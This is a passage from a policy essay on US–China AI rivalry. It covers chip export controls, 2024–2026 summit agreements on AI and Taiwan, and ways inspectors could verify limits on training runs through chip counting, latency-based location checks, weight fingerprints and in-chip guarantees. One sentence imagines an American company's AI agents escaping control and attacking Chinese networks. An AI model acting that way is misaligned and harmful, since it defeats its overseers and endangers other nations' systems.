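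The same weakness applies to the claim that the controls have kept the peace. If the controls had cut the yearly risk of war from 2% to 1%, four peaceful years would have been only slightly more likely than without them.

China's military pressure on Taiwan offers a little more evidence, because there are more events to examine. The large exercises of August 2022 followed a visit by Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, and came two months before the first broad chip controls. Another large exercise followed the inauguration of Taiwan's president Lai Ching-te in May 2024. Beijing was responding to what both events implied about Taiwan's status. No exercise on that scale has so clearly followed a chip rule.

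The four years also tested only a mild version of the policy, since China stayed within about eight months of the best American models. A lead that Chinese leaders thought they could never close would give them a motive for preventive war. The controls have not produced such a lead so far, though some of their supporters hope they will.

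## Agreed limits with China as an alternative or a complement

China would have less reason to fight early if it trusted the United States not to exploit a lead in AI. A bare promise would be hard to believe, but China could more easily trust limits that both governments could check. Such limits would also help American companies that want to slow down but fear that their Chinese rivals will not.

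### Four kinds of restraint

People who call for restraint towards China may have any of four policies in mind.

| Policy | What the United States would do | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| **Easing controls** | Sell China more chips or chipmaking tools | Stronger Chinese forces |
| **Joint pacing** | Slow some AI development if China does the same | Secret Chinese projects |
| **Military limits** | Keep AI from making certain decisions, such as launching nuclear weapons | Hidden cheating, which is very hard to detect |
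| **Assurances on Taiwan** | Promise not to support the island's independence | A commitment that looks weaker, and an anxious Taiwan |

Few people want all four. Dario Amodei wants to work with China on AI safety while keeping the chip controls. Jensen Huang's case for selling chips does not depend on any limits. Bonnie Glaser and her co-authors want both assurances about Taiwan and a stronger defence of the island.

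If the export controls reduce China's chance of winning by 3 percentage points, as guessed earlier, and Taiwan is worth 100 to China, lifting them adds 3 to the value of attacking. Lifting them therefore helps keep the peace only if it also adds more than 3 to the value of peace. A believable assurance about Taiwan raises the value of peace without making China's forces stronger.

### What the two governments have agreed

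President Biden and Xi Jinping reached the first notable agreement in Lima in November 2024. Both governments said that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement set up no inspections and left each side free to use AI to detect an attack or recommend a response. It also required little of either government, since neither had shown any wish to let a machine decide.

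Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met three times in 2026. Their May summit in Beijing produced the slogan "a constructive China–U.S. relationship of strategic stability". Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) credits the summit with making the two countries' approach to AI more pragmatic.

At talks in New York on 20 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed that each country alert the other to AI incidents serious enough to count as national security events (Stanciuc, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, 2026). Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, said the talks excluded controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, the issue Beijing has most consistently wanted to reopen. China's Xinhua reported only that the two sides had discussed AI (*Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues*,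 2026).

Six days later, after a summit in Washington, both governments announced a channel for AI incidents and an AI dialogue in November, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). China's foreign ministry added that the two sides would sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces. The two accounts agree on substance but differ in terminology. The White House said both countries would now call AI "super intelligence", but Chinese state media kept using "artificial intelligence".

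The September deal commits the parties to little more than talks. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, points out that nobody has explained which incidents would qualify or what a warning would contain. The channel could still help if an American company's AI agents escaped control and attacked Chinese networks. Beijing might take this for an attack by the US government, and a quick call could correct the mistake. That would require the other side to answer, and in February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

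Before the third summit, Bessent said he also expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Accounts of the summit itself, held in Shenzhen on 19 November, diverge more. Trump told NBC that he and Xi had agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI but had not discussed what "minimum" meant, BigGo Finance reported in *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The next day Bessent described an agreement on military AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). In one sentence he gave two versions of it, first that humans would be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, then that AI would not act alone in "major military actions".

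The first version would rule out the automatic guns that warships already use against incoming missiles, while the second might allow a swarm of drones to choose its own targets in a small battle. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the agreement would work.

The Chinese readout does not report an agreement on military AI. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi says the two countries should coordinate against AI's safety risks and ensure that it "always remains under human control". This is compatible with what Bessent described, but it is one leader's recommendation and does not mention weapons. The readout does not mention chips either, although the new American rule on remote access took effect the same day, as AsiaOne's *As Trump basks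 in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026) reported. Until the two governments publish a common text, neither can accuse the other of breaking a commitment made in Shenzhen.

### Whether to trade the controls for limits

Washington has already bargained with chip controls, but not to obtain limits on AI. In July 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked the resumption of H20 sales to a deal on Chinese rare-earth magnets. When Washington opened the way for H200 sales, the government was supposed to receive a quarter of the proceeds. Dan Wang of the Eurasia Group, a consultancy, told Reuters that China had secured an easing of the technology embargo while the United States had strategically "gained nothing".

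People who favour trading controls for limits might ask China to declare its largest data centres, admit inspectors and cap its biggest training runs, in return for the United States licensing more chips. But it is hard to find something that Beijing wants and Washington can safely give. Beijing has turned away most of the H200s on offer. The *Financial Times* reported in August 2025 that Chinese officials wanted easier access to high-bandwidth memory, but memory is the tightest constraint on Huawei's production, so supplying it would let Huawei make more chips.

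Giving China chipmaking machines in exchange for inspections would be even riskier, because the machines would strengthen China for many years, while China could quickly expel the inspectors. Exchanging things that either side can stop, such as monthly deliveries of chips for continued inspections, would be safer. Shen Weizhong, a former Chinese diplomat, told Reuters that Beijing has learned to carry out its promises "step by step", so small exchanges might suit it too.

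Chatham House's analysis offers a reason to exchange chip controls for agreed limits soon. It argues that chips are not a permanent chokepoint, because smuggling is widespread, better algorithms reduce the need for chips, and countries increasingly benefit from spreading AI through their economies rather than building the best model. If it is right, the United States will be able to get less in return for lifting the controls each year. But Chatham House does not propose such an exchange, and it complains that Washington's frequent policy changes leave allies unable to plan. Turning chip sales on and off to reward Beijing would make that problem worse. Chatham House would rather add other controls, such as thresholds on training compute, restrictions on large-scale use of models, and checks on who rents frontier systems through the cloud.

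Others think the United States should never trade away the controls, because no Chinese promise could make up for stronger Chinese forces. Greer's exclusion of chips from the AI talks fits this view. The AI OVERWATCH Act would partly write that view into law by temporarily barring sales of Blackwell-class chips. The Heritage Foundation (2026), a conservative think tank, took a similar view of the September summit as a whole, and wanted China to carry out its earlier commitments and the United States to avoid "strategic concessions".

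The agreements so far give this position some support, since Washington obtained the 2024 statement and the incident channel without giving up any controls. But those agreements required very little of China. Inspections would require far more, and Beijing has no reason to accept them if nothing it does can get the controls lifted. Chatham House's argument also counts most against this position, because a government that refuses to trade its controls while they are losing value may end up with neither useful controls nor an agreement.

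A third group thinks the controls make agreed limits possible by giving the United States either leverage or time. In practice, these two arguments require conflicting policies. Leverage works only if Washington would ease the controls for the right offer, as NATO was willing to give up its new missiles in the 1980s, while buying time requires keeping the controls in place.

Amodei relies mainly on time. In November 2026 he suggested that companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before letting a much stronger model help build the next one. The best Chinese model trailed by eight months in the US government's tests, so three or four such waits would use up the American lead. American companies could take one or two waits alone, but a lasting slowdown would need Chinese developers to wait as well. If Chatham House is right about algorithms, the controls will also delay China by less than they do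 now, which is probably only about four months.

In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the research themselves. Without such tools, negotiators who offered chips for a slowdown could not tell whether they were getting one. People who want to buy time also need the tools, because otherwise they will be no better able to slow down when that time runs out. The letter is hardest to reconcile with rejecting all bargaining with Beijing, because a slower pace would not last long if China ignored it. Even so, a deal with China would not necessarily have to include chips.

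Neither the US nor China seems close to agreeing to pace AI development jointly. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told ABC News in *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) that both governments want to avoid a catastrophe, but that strong joint action is "very difficult" because of the value they place on AI in their competition. Trump said in September that "whoever wins with AI wins".

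### Assurances about Taiwan

In *Taiwan and the True Sources of Deterrence* (2024), Bonnie Glaser, Jessica Chen Weiss and Thomas Christensen argue that threats should be accompanied by assurances. They want Taiwan to become harder to invade and American forces in the region to become harder to destroy. But they say Washington has worked on its threats and neglected to assure China that it won't use its military protection to make Taiwan's separation permanent. If Chinese leaders conclude that it will, they gain nothing by waiting.

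The three scholars therefore ask American officials to avoid symbolic steps towards recognising Taiwan as a state, and to stop describing it as a strategic asset that America must keep from China. They want Washington to make clear that it would accept any settlement Taiwan and China reach peacefully. They also ask for assurances from Taiwan and China. Taiwan's ruling party could freeze the clause in its charter that calls for independence, and Beijing could reduce its military pressure on the island.

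Trump gave a version of the American assurance in Shenzhen. According to Xinhua, he told Xi that the United States does not support "Taiwan independence". Outlook India's *Trump Xi Taiwan* (2026) described this statement as an assurance. The wording follows long-standing American policy, but Beijing has wanted Washington to go further and say that it "opposes" independence.

The way Trump gives assurances makes them less useful. He told Xi that the two countries would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge", as Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. A promise that depends on both men expires when one of them leaves office. A president can also easily abandon a promise that only the other side has published. After the May summit, the White House's account left Taiwan out, while Beijing's called it the most important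 issue between the two countries, according to Fox News.

Xi has offered general reassurance in return. At the White House in September, he called for a relationship with "moderate competition" and "promises of peace", according to Xinhua's *Xi calls for translating new vision of China-U.S. relationship into action* (2026). But China has never ruled out using force against Taiwan.

Kuo, Hunzeker and Christopher may be right that China's wants matter more than its fears, but an assurance is still worth giving if China is partly afraid. Unlike a shipment of chips, it would not strengthen an invasion force. Its main drawback is that it weakens Taiwan's confidence, which is why Glaser and her co-authors combine it with arms. Washington could also give an assurance about the chip controls by stating what they are not meant to achieve and what would end them.

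### What inspectors could check

A limit on AI development needs a way to catch cheating, and compute is the easiest input to count. Large data centres are difficult to hide. At 1.5 to 2 kilowatts a chip, 100,000 chips draw 150 to 200 megawatts, and satellite images can show the substations and cooling equipment. Inspectors could then visit the building and compare the serial numbers of its chips with factory records.

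Software can check roughly where a chip is. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back, and the server times the reply. Nothing travels faster than light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds means that the chip is no more than 1,500 kilometres away. If a server in Singapore receives such a reply, the chip cannot be in mainland China, because even Hainan, China's southern island province, is nearly 2,000 kilometres away. A cheat can only delay the reply, which makes the chip seem farther away. Nvidia said in December 2025 that it had built optional software for locating its chips.

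It is harder to find out what a chip has been doing. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed a method for checking large training runs:

1. Each chip occasionally stores a fingerprint of the model weights it is working on. The fingerprint is a short code that would change if the weights did, but does not reveal them.
2. The developer keeps a record of the run, including the data, the code and saved copies of the model.
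3. Inspectors choose chips at random and read their fingerprints.
4. The developer produces the records that match. Inspectors rerun short stretches of the training on computers both sides trust, to confirm that the records are genuine.
5. A fingerprint that no record explains is evidence of a secret run.

The inspectors would not need to examine many chips. If a cheat uses a share f of all the chips and inspectors check n of them at random, the chance of catching it is

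**1 − (1 − f)ⁿ**

The three-month run of 10²⁶ operations described earlier would need about 33,000 chips, or 1.7% of China's total, so checking about 170 chips would give a 95% chance of finding it. This assumes that inspectors can choose from a complete list of chips.

### Guarantees inside the chip

Chips could also enforce a limit themselves, so that inspectors would visit less often. Designs for such hardware guarantees vary, but one might work as follows:

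1. The factory gives each chip a secret key and records its serial number.
2. A small security processor beside the chip lets it run only approved control software, which contains the agreed rule. The rule might cap the number of chips that can work together.
3. When chips connect, their security processors identify one another and refuse fast links beyond the cap.
4. The security processor signs a report that the chip has obeyed the rule. Inspectors can verify the signature without seeing the model.
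5. The chip's permission to run expires every few months. If the owner breaks the agreement, nobody renews it and the chip stops.
6. A sealed case erases the key if anyone opens it.

Current AI chips already have some of these parts, including secret keys and signed control software. Nobody has shown that the whole system would withstand a government that owns thousands of the chips and can attack them for months in its own laboratories. Chips already in use would need extra equipment or much closer inspection.

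Better locks would do less to solve other problems. Much of today's training consists of letting a model attempt tasks and learn from the results, so from outside it looks a lot like ordinary use. Rerunning part of a training run also gives slightly different numbers on different machines, which might let a developer hide cheating. And if algorithms become six times as efficient each year, a developer could match today's 33,000-chip run with about 5,500 chips next year and 920 the year after. A fixed limit on compute would soon permit what it was meant to prevent, so Chatham House's objection to chip controls applies to agreed limits as well.

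Inspectors have almost no way to verify promises about military AI. A drone that needs human approval to fire today could lose that restriction in a software update, and no army will show a rival its weapons code. Countries have little reason to fear getting caught if they break such promises, but they may keep them because they distrust the machines.

Both sides would also have to trust the hardware. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged back doors in its H20 chip, which Nvidia denied. Beijing is unlikely to accept an American chip that America can switch off, unless Chinese engineers help to design the mechanism and the same rule applies to American data centres.

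### Chips that nobody has declared

The inspectors' list of declared chips would not include smuggled ones. By Epoch AI's median estimate, China had enough smuggled chips at the end of 2025 for twenty simultaneous runs of 10²⁶ operations. Inspectors would not find those runs by sampling declared chips. The top of Epoch's range is more than five times the bottom, so Washington could not tell whether a Chinese declaration was complete. Beijing might not know either, since the owners have been hiding their purchases. An amnesty for anyone who registers smuggled chips would help, but a government planning to cheat would leave some unregistered.

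The United States cannot legally require a guarantee in chips made in China. Beijing would have to order Huawei to include one and let inspectors see production records at SMIC, the chipmaker it most wants to protect from American pressure. Beijing would surely ask for the same access to American chip designers and data centres.

Some of the present controls would make such an agreement harder to verify, while others would make it easier. Refusing to sell chips pushes Chinese developers towards smuggled and Chinese-made ones, which inspectors would find hardest to track. Restricting chipmaking machines and memory keeps the number of Chinese-made chips down, and enforcement against smuggling keeps the hidden stock from growing. A government that wanted a verifiable agreement later would therefore be strict about machines and smuggling, and might sell China chips with built-in guarantees in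 exchange for a full declaration of the rest of its chips. It would first have to make an offer that Beijing wanted, and Beijing has been turning away H200s even though they come with no such guarantees.
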